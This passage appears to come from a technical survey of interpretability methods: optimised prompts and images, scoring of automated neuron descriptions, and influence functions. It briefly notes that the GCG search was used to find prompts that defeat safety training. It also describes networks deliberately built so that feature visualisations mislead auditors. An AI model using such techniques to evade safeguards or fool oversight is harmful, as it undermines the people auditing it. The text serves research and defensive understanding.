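Text is harder to optimise than images because words, unlike pixel brightness, can't be changed in small steps. A program can smoothly adjust the vector that represents a token, but the result usually matches no real token. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) point out in *Fluent dreaming for language models* that replacing that vector with the nearest real token's can leave the unit with a low activation. Trying every prompt is impossible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $2.4\times10^{56}$ prompts of 12 tokens.

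Their method searches real tokens and uses the gradient only to decide which replacements to try. It writes each token as a list of zeros with a single 1, so that the gradient has an entry for every token in the vocabulary. The estimated effect of replacing token $u$ with token $v$ at position $i$ is

$$\Delta f\approx\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{i,v}}-\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{i,u}},$$

where $e_{i,v}$ is the entry for token $v$ at that position. The estimate is crude, because swapping a token is not a small change. The program therefore runs a sample of the promising candidates through the model and measures the activation. Zou and colleagues had used this search, called Greedy Coordinate Gradient or GCG, in 2023 to find prompts that defeat a model's safety training.

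On its own, GCG tends to produce gibberish. Thompson and colleagues added a penalty for text that the language model considers improbable:

$$L_\lambda(t)=f(t)-\lambda\cdot\frac1n\sum_i-\log p(t_{i+1}\mid t_1,\dots,t_i).$$

The average is called the cross-entropy, and lower values mean more fluent text. The best $\lambda$ varies from unit to unit, so the Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) algorithm keeps eight prompts and scores each with a different $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10. In every round, it makes 32 variants of each prompt and keeps the best variant for each $\lambda$. A run of 300 rounds tests about 77,000 variants and takes around 200 seconds on one GPU.

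The output prompts range from fluent to garbled. The table shows four for an early-layer neuron in the language model Pythia-12B. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, and a typical 12-token passage has a perplexity of about 40.

| Perplexity | Activation | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | −0.05 | HRC) and other discoursing members held a meeting |
| 82 | 2.59 | HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap |
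| 549 | 4.71 | HRC) and other discoursing organizationsPosted In |
| 156,520 | 6.71 | OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent |

The activation rises steadily as the text gets worse, and none of the prompts makes it obvious what the neuron responds to.

Another neuron gave much clearer results. It was active on "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and misspellings such as "exmaple", which would be hard to find by searching a dataset. Thompson and colleagues also found prompts that combine several of these phrases, and suggest that each extra phrase raises the activation. Their published examples support this only weakly. The two highest activations, 10.2 and 10.1, came from the ordinary phrases "example," and "so for example" after garbled text, which probably contributed.

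The search is also unreliable. In 60 runs on this neuron from different random prompts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. A researcher who ran EPO once and got 2.4 might never learn that the neuron responds to examples. In the experiments by Erhan and colleagues, by contrast, most of the nine starts led to the same pattern.

For this neuron, generated prompts reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher than equally fluent passages among the top examples from 500 million tokens of text. That advantage may not be general. The researchers also maximised activation along random directions, 50 at each of seven layers. With no limit on fluency, EPO reached higher activations than a search through 100 million tokens of text. When they kept only reasonably fluent prompts, the natural text reached slightly higher activations.

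### Later methods for language models

In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tried to make the prompts more fluent by using other language models. EPO-Assist asks GPT-4o for new variations of the current prompts every 50 rounds. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens with the highest activations and some random ones, then uses a model that can fill gaps in text to rewrite the rest.

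In a test on 205 sparse autoencoder features, EPO-Inpainting reached a higher activation than standard EPO on 60% of features and a higher activation than the top natural examples on 97%. The test counted only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. That upper limit is generous, since Thompson and colleagues treated about 6 as the edge of ordinary text, although with a different model. For one feature, the generated prompts showed that the published description was misleading, because the feature responded mostly to the number "1".

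*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) does more work to construct the starting prompts. It builds them from likely next tokens, then improves them with a mix of gradient-guided swaps and swaps to which the language model assigns high probability. It keeps three groups of prompts separate so that they don't all converge on one solution. On 486 features in Gemma 2 2B, it reached a higher activation than EPO on 79% and a higher activation than GCG on 70%.

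Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG beat EPO on 63% of features, while Graham and colleagues found that EPO beat GCG on 92%. These results are compatible because Cardoso and colleagues compared activations regardless of fluency and gave GCG six independent attempts, whereas Graham and colleagues excluded text outside their fluency range, which removed most of GCG's output.

Cardoso and colleagues also questioned whether fluency makes prompts easier to interpret. Three raters, one of them an author, scored prompts for 60 features from 1 to 5. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG made no significant difference to the scores, while ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher. For plain GCG, prompts with higher activations tended to get higher ratings (correlation 0.65). But the raters also saw an explanation of each feature and its top natural examples. The ratings therefore measure how well a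 prompt matches a known pattern, and judging that is easier than working out an unknown pattern from the prompt.

### Do the images help people predict activations?

If a generated image shows what a unit responds to, people who see it should be able to predict the unit's activation on new images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with channels of InceptionV1, the network that Olah and colleagues had studied. Participants saw reference images for a channel, then chose which of two new photographs they thought activated it more. One of the two activated the channel strongly and the other did not. The reference images were either images generated with the channel objective or natural photographs that activate the channel strongly.

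The ten participants in the main experiment were right 82% of the time with generated images and 92% with natural ones, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also more confident with natural images and answered almost four seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, answers were correct 65% of the time with a single generated image and 73% with a single natural one. Experts did no better than other participants.

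So the generated images contained useful information, but the task favours natural reference images. If a channel responds to dogs' eyes, its top photographs show whole dogs, and so does the correct answer. A participant can choose correctly by matching the dogs, without knowing that the channel responds to the eyes.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that depends more on causes. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel and covered a different 90-by-90-pixel square in each. One square was where covering the image lowered the activation most, and the other was where it lowered it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the channel more. In total 323 online workers took part, and the analysis used 50 for each type of reference:

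| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Generated | 67–68% |
| Natural, blurred or a mixture | 66–67% |

Generated images helped by seven or eight percentage points, no more than the alternatives did. This directly tests the main argument for the technique, that optimisation separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it. The benefit didn't appear for these users on this task. However, a large square can cover both an eye and much of the face around it, so the test might miss finer distinctions that generated images do show.

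### Networks that produce misleading pictures

A generated image can also have nothing to do with the unit's ordinary behaviour. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which this happens. Suppose $F$ is a unit that responds to feathers and $D$ is a unit that responds to donuts. They trained a classifier $E$ to output 1 for natural images and 0 for the images that arise during optimisation, and combined the three in a new unit $A$. In simplified form, with a very large constant $k$:

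$$B=\mathrm{ReLU}(D-kE),\qquad C=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(F-k(1-E)\big),\qquad A=B+C.$$

On a photograph, $E$ is 1, so $B$ is 0 and $A$ equals $F$. During optimisation, $E$ is 0, so $C$ is 0 and $A$ equals $D$. Unit $A$ therefore detects feathers in photographs, but its optimised image shows a donut. When the researchers altered every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 in this way, accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

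Their other method needs no classifier. Optimised images usually activate a unit much more than any photograph does, so the researchers added units that stay at zero until the activation exceeds the highest value natural images produce. With these units added to another network, optimising each of the 512 channels in one layer produced nearly the same image, and the network's accuracy did not change.

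Even an unaltered network can process optimised images differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations in each layer of an unaltered InceptionV1 for photographs of a class, such as cats, and for an optimised image of the same class. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The score was near 0 for roughly the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, the activations for an optimised cat image were about as similar to those for cat photographs as the activations for an airplane photograph were.

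They conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images. The result supports this for the class units in the last layer, but it is weaker evidence about hidden units, which they didn't test. Comparing whole layers also counts every difference in colour and background, so an image could score low even if it contains the part that activates the target unit.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a general limit. Suppose a researcher knows the inputs where a unit reaches its minimum and maximum, and its activation at both. For neural networks in general, no way of using this information can guarantee a better prediction for other inputs than guessing halfway between the two. A simple example with inputs between 0 and 1 shows why:

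$$u=0.99x_1+0.01x_2,\qquad v=0.01x_1+0.99x_2.$$

Both units have a minimum of 0 at $(0,0)$ and a maximum of 1 at $(1,1)$, so their optimised inputs are identical. But at $(1,0)$, $u$ is 0.99 and $v$ is 0.01. With a limit on the input's length, like the one Erhan and colleagues used, the two units would have different optimised inputs, because each would be proportional to that unit's weights. The limit would not, in general, separate units that combine their inputs in more complicated ways.

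The theorem is about what can be guaranteed, and it doesn't show that trained networks usually behave like the worst case. Participants were right 82% of the time with generated images, which suggests that trained networks often don't behave that way.

### The case for using them anyway

Defenders of feature visualisation never claimed that it was enough by itself. In 2017, Olah and colleagues said that it wasn't, warned that one image may show only part of what a unit responds to, and compared their images with natural examples. A fooling circuit requires someone to alter the network, which Geirhos and colleagues agree will rarely be realistic, but the possibility would matter to an outside auditor who has to trust a network that somebody else trained. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis, and always together with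 other methods.

For language models, Thompson and colleagues consider unnatural inputs an advantage. Real users write things that the training data doesn't contain, sometimes to provoke a failure, and a search limited to existing text would miss such triggers. This is a good reason to generate inputs, but they are evidence of what could activate a unit rather than what usually does.

An optimised image or text, taken as a whole, is sufficient to produce the measured activation. Some parts of it may be unnecessary, because a regulariser added them or the channel objective rewarded extra copies of a pattern.

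The activation the search reaches is a lower bound on the unit's maximum, since the search may have stopped too early. Cardoso and colleagues divide this activation by the unit's highest activation on natural text. If the ratio is below 1, the dataset contains an input that activates the unit more strongly than the one the search found. A ratio far above 1 means the search pushed the unit into a range it may never reach in ordinary use, where the silent units operated.

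An optimised input, like a unit's top natural examples, shows only what activates the unit most strongly. For the neuron that responds to "for example", almost every activation above 5 came from that or a similar phrase, but many unrelated prompts produced activations up to 5.

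## Testing written descriptions of units

Someone has to describe what a unit's top examples, edited inputs and generated inputs have in common. A network can have hundreds of thousands of units, so researchers now have language models write the descriptions. Researchers can test a description by using it to predict how the unit will behave on inputs nobody has looked at yet, then checking the predictions.

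### Explain, simulate, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the standard procedure. They used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in the MLP blocks of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) summarises the three steps:

1. **Explain.** GPT-4 reads five excerpts of 64 tokens that strongly activate the neuron, along with the activation at each token, and writes a short description.
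2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 then receives only the description and some new text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. **Score.** A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

If $a_i$ is the real activation at token $i$ and $\hat a_i$ is the predicted one, the score is the Pearson correlation over all the tokens in all the test texts:

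$$r=\frac{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)(\hat a_i-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)^2}\sqrt{\sum_i(\hat a_i-\bar{\hat a})^2}}.$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship. The scale doesn't matter, so predictions that are all half the true value still score 1.

Bills and colleagues also tested descriptions by replacing the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measuring how much the model's output changed. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, give the formula for this ablation score:

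$$1-\frac{\text{change in output with predicted activations}}{\text{change in output with the neuron's average activation}}.$$

A description that is no better than a constant gets 0. This test takes a lot of compute, and correlation gave similar enough results that the researchers mostly used it instead. They also checked that people preferred the higher-scoring descriptions, in case GPT-4 was writing descriptions that only GPT-4 could use.

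According to OpenAI's summary, published under the same title, the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, though over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. The average score was about 0.15, which corresponds to roughly 2% of the variation in activation. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models, and people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. Having GPT-4 think of counterexamples and revise its descriptions helped.

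Part of the problem may be that single neurons respond to unrelated things. Bills and colleagues searched one layer for directions that were easy to describe, and these scored an average of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. But the search adjusted each direction to raise this score, so the gap doesn't show that such directions are more meaningful than neurons.

### Later systems

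Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, made the procedure cheaper and more accurate. They worked at Transluce, a research lab, and described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, treating positive and negative activations separately. Their main improvement was to generate many descriptions of each neuron and keep the one with the highest score. For one neuron, the candidates included these:

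| Description | Score |
|---|---|
| Terms related to technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Tokens with certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |

The first two sound just as plausible as the last, and only the test shows that they are wrong.

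Testing 25 candidate descriptions for every neuron with a large model would have cost too much, so Choi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict activations from descriptions. The total cost was less than five cents per neuron. On 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions by a human expert, one of the researchers. But the expert tried only about three descriptions per neuron, while the automatic method tried 25.

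The trained simulator may also have learned associations that a person reading the description wouldn't make. With an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model as the simulator, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, with the automatic descriptions still slightly ahead. The absolute scores therefore depend heavily on who or what makes the predictions.

There can be millions of sparse autoencoder features, so researchers often use cheaper tests in which a model answers yes or no instead of giving a number for every token. In detection, the model reads the description and decides whether a text activates the feature. In fuzzing, it decides whether the marked tokens in a text fit the description. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) developed this approach because covering every feature in a single family of models can require tens of millions of descriptions.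 EleutherAI, a research group that released software for the task, put the cost of interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

Image networks need a different simulator. Oikarinen and Weng used SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text fits an image, to predict activations from descriptions. *LINE* (2026), which has a language model write and revise descriptions of vision neurons, uses the same test. Oikarinen and Weng argue that one model should write the descriptions and a different model should test them. If both models make the same error about a word's meaning, a wrong description can get a high score.

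Another system, *NeuronScope* (2026), describes neurons that respond to several things. A single sentence covering them all tends to be vague, so the system splits a draft description into separate meanings and revises each against the neuron's activations.

Recent average scores for language models vary widely:

- In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, the average simulation score for features of Pythia-160M, a small language model, ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on the corpus.
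- Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested 49 features of GPT-2 small on ordinary text cut at random points. The average was 0.33 with a commercial prediction model and 0.19 with an open 8-billion-parameter one.

These studies used different units, simulators and test texts, so the numbers can't be compared directly with each other or with the 0.15 from 2023.

### Do the descriptions pick out the right inputs?

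Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined the best descriptions from Bills and colleagues. They sampled 300 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 and treated each description as a claim that the neuron is active on everything that fits it and on nothing else. They then measured two kinds of error:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{matching inputs that activate the neuron}}{\text{all matching inputs}},$$

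$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{matching inputs that activate the neuron}}{\text{all inputs that activate the neuron}}.$$

Researchers measured precision by having GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. They measured recall by searching a large corpus for tokens that activate the neuron and having GPT-3.5 judge whether each fits the description.

Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. The F1 score, which combines the two and is high only if both are, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for randomly paired descriptions. In the test sentences, one neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

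The test is strict in that it counts any activation above zero. If a neuron is strongly active on days of the week and barely active on many other words, the description "days of the week" would have low recall, even though it captures the neuron's main behaviour. Low recall may be acceptable for a rough label, but it would matter for predicting when the neuron is silent.

Some of the descriptions were also too vague to test cleanly. More than 30% of the descriptions in the full dataset contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could include pasta or only pizza toppings. Another description, "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", leaves it unclear whether the neuron should be active on 1995. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations.

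They also tested whether neurons play the causal role that their descriptions suggest. For example, if a set of neurons represents years, then giving those neurons the activations they had for "The year after 2000 is" while the model processes "The year after 2023 is" should change its answer from 2024 to 2001. The researchers ranked neurons by how well descriptions linked them to a concept, then swapped the activations of a growing share, from the top 1% to all of them. Each time, they counted how often the answer changed as expected. The tasks involved numbers, verbs, times and places.

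On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as random ones. Only those chosen for numbers had more. Neurons chosen because their measured activations followed the concept had far more effect on every task. So the layers contained neurons that carried the concept, but the descriptions did not reliably identify them.

Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron was enough to change the model's behaviour. This makes the causal test a weak check on any one description. If a model spreads a concept over hundreds of neurons, a description of what activates one of them may be correct even though changing that neuron alone has no visible effect.

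### Scores that favour the wrong description

Researchers have tested descriptions in so many ways that the results are hard to compare. Oikarinen and colleagues showed in 2025 that 19 existing methods fit one framework. For a set of test inputs, let $a$ list the unit's activations and $c$ list how far the description applies to each input. Every method calculates a score $s(a,c)$. The methods differ in the formula for $s$, the source of $c$, the inputs they use, and whether they compare whole inputs or single pixels or tokens.

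| Method | Where $c$ comes from | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| People judge whether a description fits the top images | Human judgments | Recall |
| Network Dissection | Pixel labels | Intersection over union (IoU) |
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-4's predictions | Correlation |
| Huang and colleagues | Generated sentences and GPT-3.5's judgments | F1 |

The choice of formula matters even in a tiny example. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds to pets and six test images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the first three, so $a=(1,1,1,0,0,0)$. The candidate descriptions give:

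$$c_{\text{dog}}=(1,0,1,0,0,0),\quad c_{\text{cat}}=(0,1,0,0,0,0),$$
$$c_{\text{pet}}=(1,1,1,0,0,0),\quad c_{\text{animal}}=(1,1,1,1,1,1).$$

"Dog" fits two images, and both activate the neuron, so its precision is $2/2=1$. It covers two of the three activating images, so its recall is $2/3$. Its IoU is also $2/3$, because two images both fit the description and activate the neuron, and three do at least one of these. "Animal" fits all six images, including the three activating ones, so its recall is $3/3=1$, while its precision and IoU are both $3/6$.

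| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Recall gives "pet" and "animal" the same score, because broadening a description never makes it miss an activating image. "Dog" and "cat" get the same precision as "pet", because precision doesn't penalise a description for leaving out activating images. IoU and F1 penalise a description both for missing activating images and for including non-activating ones, so only "pet" gets a perfect score.

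Correlation also gives "pet" a score of 1 and gives "dog" 0.71. It is undefined for "animal" because every image shows an animal, so $c$ never varies. Adding a photograph of a car, which does not activate the neuron, would give "animal" a correlation of 0.35 and leave "pet" at 1.

The same weakness affects the common practice of showing people a unit's top images and asking whether a description fits. This measures only recall, so an overly broad description such as "animal" would pass. *From Input to Output* (2026), which describes sparse autoencoder features, also tests whether a description excludes inputs just outside the feature's range. Its input score is the harmonic mean of the two results, so a description must do well on both to score highly.

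### Deleting labels and adding false ones

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the pets example into two checks for any scoring formula. Both start from a correct description, with $c$ equal to 1 where it applies and 0 elsewhere:

- **Missing labels:** change each 1 to 0 with a probability of one half. The description now behaves like one that is too narrow.
- **Extra labels:** change randomly chosen 0s to 1s until there are about twice as many 1s. The description now behaves like one that is too broad.

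A useful formula should give the altered description a lower score. The researchers scaled every formula to run from 0 to 1 and counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001. A formula passed if its score fell by that much for over 90% of units on both checks. They used real units from eight combinations of model and dataset, including images and text, and simulated units that match a concept exactly. The table shows some of the 18 formulas, with results for real units first and simulated ones second.

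| Formula | Missing labels detected | Extra labels detected | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99%, 100% | 100%, 100% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99%, 100% | 99%, 100% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 96%, 100% | 99%, 100% | Yes |
| IoU | 94%, 100% | 100%, 100% | Yes |
| F1 | 94%, 100% | 100%, 100% | Yes |
| Recall | 99%, 100% | 0%, 0% | No |
| Precision | 46%, 0% | 100%, 100% | No |
| AUC | 95%, 100% | 59%, 60% | No |
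| Accuracy | 24%, 60% | 70%, 70% | No |
| Difference in average activation | 60%, 60% | 99%, 100% | No |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 88%, 100% | 60%, 44% | No |

Only the first five passed. AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall at every threshold. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen activating input gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen non-activating one.

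Most of the failures occur because most units rarely activate and most concepts rarely appear. Suppose a unit is active on 10 of 10,000 images, and a description fits those 10 and 10 others. Half of the images it picks out are wrong, and its IoU is 0.5. But its accuracy is 99.9% and its AUC is 0.9995, because both also count the 9,980 images it correctly excludes. For units that activate even less often, an overly broad description lowers these two scores too little to notice. This matters most for sparse autoencoder features, because they are trained to be inactive most of the time.

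Passing the checks is a minimum requirement. The researchers also compared the formulas on units with a known meaning, such as the output neuron for a class, and measured whether correct descriptions ranked above incorrect ones. Correlation did best at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, AUPRC at 0.84, and F1 and IoU, both at 0.81. Recall scored only 0.67, but precision scored 0.80 despite failing a check, so a formula that fails isn't always much worse at this ranking. Cosine similarity has a weakness that the two checks don't reveal. Unlike correlation, it changes if a constant is added to every activation.

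Tests that use only generated inputs favor narrow descriptions. If a program generates pictures of dogs to test the description "dog" on a neuron that responds to pets, every picture will activate the neuron, and the test won't show that cats do too. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) also notes that a high average activation on generated pictures doesn't show that the neuron is specific to the label, since it may be highly active for many other labels. The paper therefore compares the generated pictures with random ones, and separately measures correlation on real photographs.

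### The choice of test inputs

Correlation passes both checks when the inputs are a random sample, but it fails the second when half of them are the unit's top examples. Bills and colleagues included top examples because a small random sample may contain nothing that activates a rare unit, but the resulting test contains very few near misses.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that is active only on "2000" and the description "the years 2000 and 2001". Suppose that in a corpus of 1,000 texts, 10 contain "2000" and 10 others contain "2001". Over the whole corpus, the description's predictions have a correlation of about 0.70 with the neuron's activity. Now take five top examples, which all contain "2000", and five random texts. The chance that none of the five random texts contains "2001" is

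$$0.99^5\approx0.95.$$

So the wrong description gets a perfect score 95% of the time. This helps explain how descriptions that scored at least 0.8 could have a precision of only 0.64. A better test would deliberately include texts with "2001".

The way researchers assemble the test can also allow high scores without any description. OpenAI's released files list each neuron's top texts first. Chen found that predicting activity at every token of the first five texts, and none elsewhere, gives a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions on the same 400 neurons. Chen chose this rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 may not have used the order. Even so, a correlation of 0.160 is weak evidence for a description if a rule that doesn't use the description does better.

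Chen found a similar shortcut in fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia. In 91% of the activating examples, the most active token was exactly in the middle. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions. The stored tests don't record which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software. When Chen placed some of the marks at random instead, the rule's accuracy was 0.880, and its advantage over the models was no longer statistically clear.

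The few available examples also did not suggest that the language models relied on the shortcut. Chen recommends reporting the best score possible without the description and repeating the test with descriptions shuffled between units. On the randomly cut texts, shuffling reduced the commercial model's score from 0.33 to 0.01, which is good evidence that the original score depended on the content of the descriptions.

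The test inputs must also be separate from those used to write the description. If all five of a neuron's top texts happen to be recipes that mention butter, "butter in recipes" will predict the neuron's activations on those texts well, even if the neuron responds to any dairy product. Choosing the best of many descriptions creates the same problem, because some will happen to fit the texts used for selection. Choi and colleagues therefore divided their data into three parts, one for writing descriptions, one for choosing among them and one for the final test. For 100 neurons, the selection and test scores differed by only 0.04 on average, so choosing among 25 candidates caused little overfitting here.

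Scores for individual features can be unstable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* repeated its tests with different random draws of examples from the same corpus. The average scores barely changed, but the ten features with the highest simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another no more than expected by chance. Rewording the descriptions had little effect on simulation scores. Simulation scores from one draw may therefore be usable when averaged over many features, but they are a poor basis for choosing a particular feature to study.

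### Correlates and causes

OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that even high-scoring descriptions may fail on unfamiliar text because they are "simply describing a correlation". Suppose a neuron responds to the word "hereby", but its description is "legal contracts". In a test set of 10,000 texts, 100 are contracts. Of these, 95 contain "hereby", as do 5 other texts. The description's predictions then have a correlation of 0.95 with the neuron's activity, even though being a contract has no effect on it. Testing more texts of the same kind won't expose the mistake, but removing "hereby" from a contract would.

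The same problem affects a newer method, natural language autoencoders, in which one model turns a whole set of activations into text and another tries to rebuild the activations from that text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the text is true. A false statement about what the activations do can score as well as a true one if its wording leads the second model to produce nearly the same activations.

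A high score also doesn't show that the network uses the described property. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three claims about a feature for sentiment: that it predicts a text's sentiment, that changing it changes the sentiment of the model's output, and that the model relies on it to judge sentiment. Simulation supports only the first claim. Chen reports that other researchers found that features from language models with random weights can also score well on such tests. A good description may therefore reflect regularities in the text rather than anything the model learned.

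Some systems let the model that writes the description run experiments first. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, a 2024 system in which GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, can generate pictures, edit them and measure how a neuron responds. It can therefore remove a suspected cause from a picture and check whether the activation falls. MAIA's developers evaluated its descriptions by comparing the neuron's average activations on generated pictures that should and shouldn't activate it. This formula failed the missing-labels check.

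## Tracing internal units back to training examples

A description such as "days of the week" may show what activates a unit, but not why the network has such a unit. The network learned its weights from training data, so researchers also ask which training examples made the unit respond as it does. They hold the input fixed and ask how the unit's activation would change if the network had learned from different examples. Attribution to the input instead holds the weights fixed and divides the activation among the parts of the input.

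The direct way to measure how a training example affects a unit is to remove the example, train the network again and compare the unit's activation on the same input. Doing this for every example would take millions of training runs. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained network. Koh and Liang brought them from statistics to neural networks in 2017, usually to estimate how removing a training example would change the loss on a test example. The derivation works for any differentiable quantity, so a unit's activation can replace that loss.

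### Putting an activation into the formula

Let $\theta$ be the network's weights and $L(z,\theta)$ the loss on training example $z$, which measures how badly the network predicts it. Suppose $\hat\theta$ minimises the average loss over $N$ examples. Now give $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon=\arg\min_\theta\left[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L(z_i,\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)\right].$$

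The gradient is zero at a minimum. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon=0$, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}+\nabla_\theta L(z)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. If $f_v(x)$ is the activation of direction $v$ (a weighted sum of a layer's neurons) on input $x$, the chain rule gives the influence of $z$ on it:

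$$\mathcal I_v(z)=\frac{df_v(x)}{d\epsilon}=-\nabla_\theta f_v(x)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

A positive score means that adding weight to $z$ would raise the activation and removing $z$ would lower it. Published formulas differ in sign. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) omits the minus sign because it estimates the effect of removing an example instead of adding weight to it.

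A unit with one weight makes the estimate easy to check. Suppose the unit computes $h=\theta x$ and is also the network's output. In 100 training examples, $x$ is always 1, and the correct answer $y$ is 1 in half of them and 3 in the other half. With a loss of $\tfrac12(h-y)^2$, the best weight is 2, so the activation on the input $x=2$ is 4. For an example with $y=3$, the loss gradient is −1, the Hessian $H$ is 1 and the gradient of the activation is 2, so the example's influence on the activation is 2. The estimated activation after removing the example, with $\epsilon=-1/100$, is 3.98, and retraining without the example gives 3.9798.

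With only two training examples, one of each kind, the formula predicts a fall from 4 to 3, but retraining gives 2. The prediction is inaccurate because removing one example removes half of the data, and the formula only works well for small changes.

### Approximating the Hessian

The Hessian $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. Counting one training example slightly more can move the weights a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat, but barely moves them where it curves steeply. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ accounts for this.

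For a network with 160 million weights, $H$ would have about $2.6\times10^{16}$ entries, so researchers have to approximate it:

| Method | What it uses in place of $H$ |
|---|---|
| GradSim | The identity matrix, which ignores curvature |
| TrackStar | A matrix of products of compressed gradients |
| K-FAC | Two small matrices for each layer |
| EK-FAC | K-FAC with a correction to the amount of curvature in each direction |

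A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has about 350 billion entries in its part of the Hessian alone. K-FAC assumes that the layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs, so it needs only the covariance matrix of each. Together, these two matrices have about 1.2 million entries.

The identity matrix is the crudest choice, but it has a simple interpretation. One step of gradient descent on $z$, with step size $\eta$, changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla L(z)$ and therefore changes the activation by about

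$$-\eta\,\nabla_\theta f_v(x)^\top\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

Researchers can also take a training step on an example and measure what changes. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) did this for 200 fine-tuning examples in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They measured how each step changed one layer's activations and used this to estimate the change in 75 sparse autoencoder features. They then calculated how the example would alter a linear model that predicts refusals from those features. Retraining without the examples that mainly affected unintended features improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over fine-tuning on all the examples. The linear model was weak, though. It was right on 69.6% of a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, while always giving the more common answer would have been right on 68.0%.

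The derivation also assumes that training found a single minimum and that $H$ has an inverse, but neither is true of most large networks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) points out that their Hessians are not invertible, and software usually adds a small constant to the curvature to make inversion possible. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore treats influence as a measure of how the trained model responds to extra weight on an example, not as a direct prediction of what retraining without it would do.

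Training is random, so two runs on the same data can produce different networks if they start from different weights or see the examples in a different order. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that we should ask how an example changes the range of networks that training might produce. They also show that influence functions can be justified without relying on a single minimum, because under certain assumptions the formula approximates the result of differentiating through every step of a long training run.

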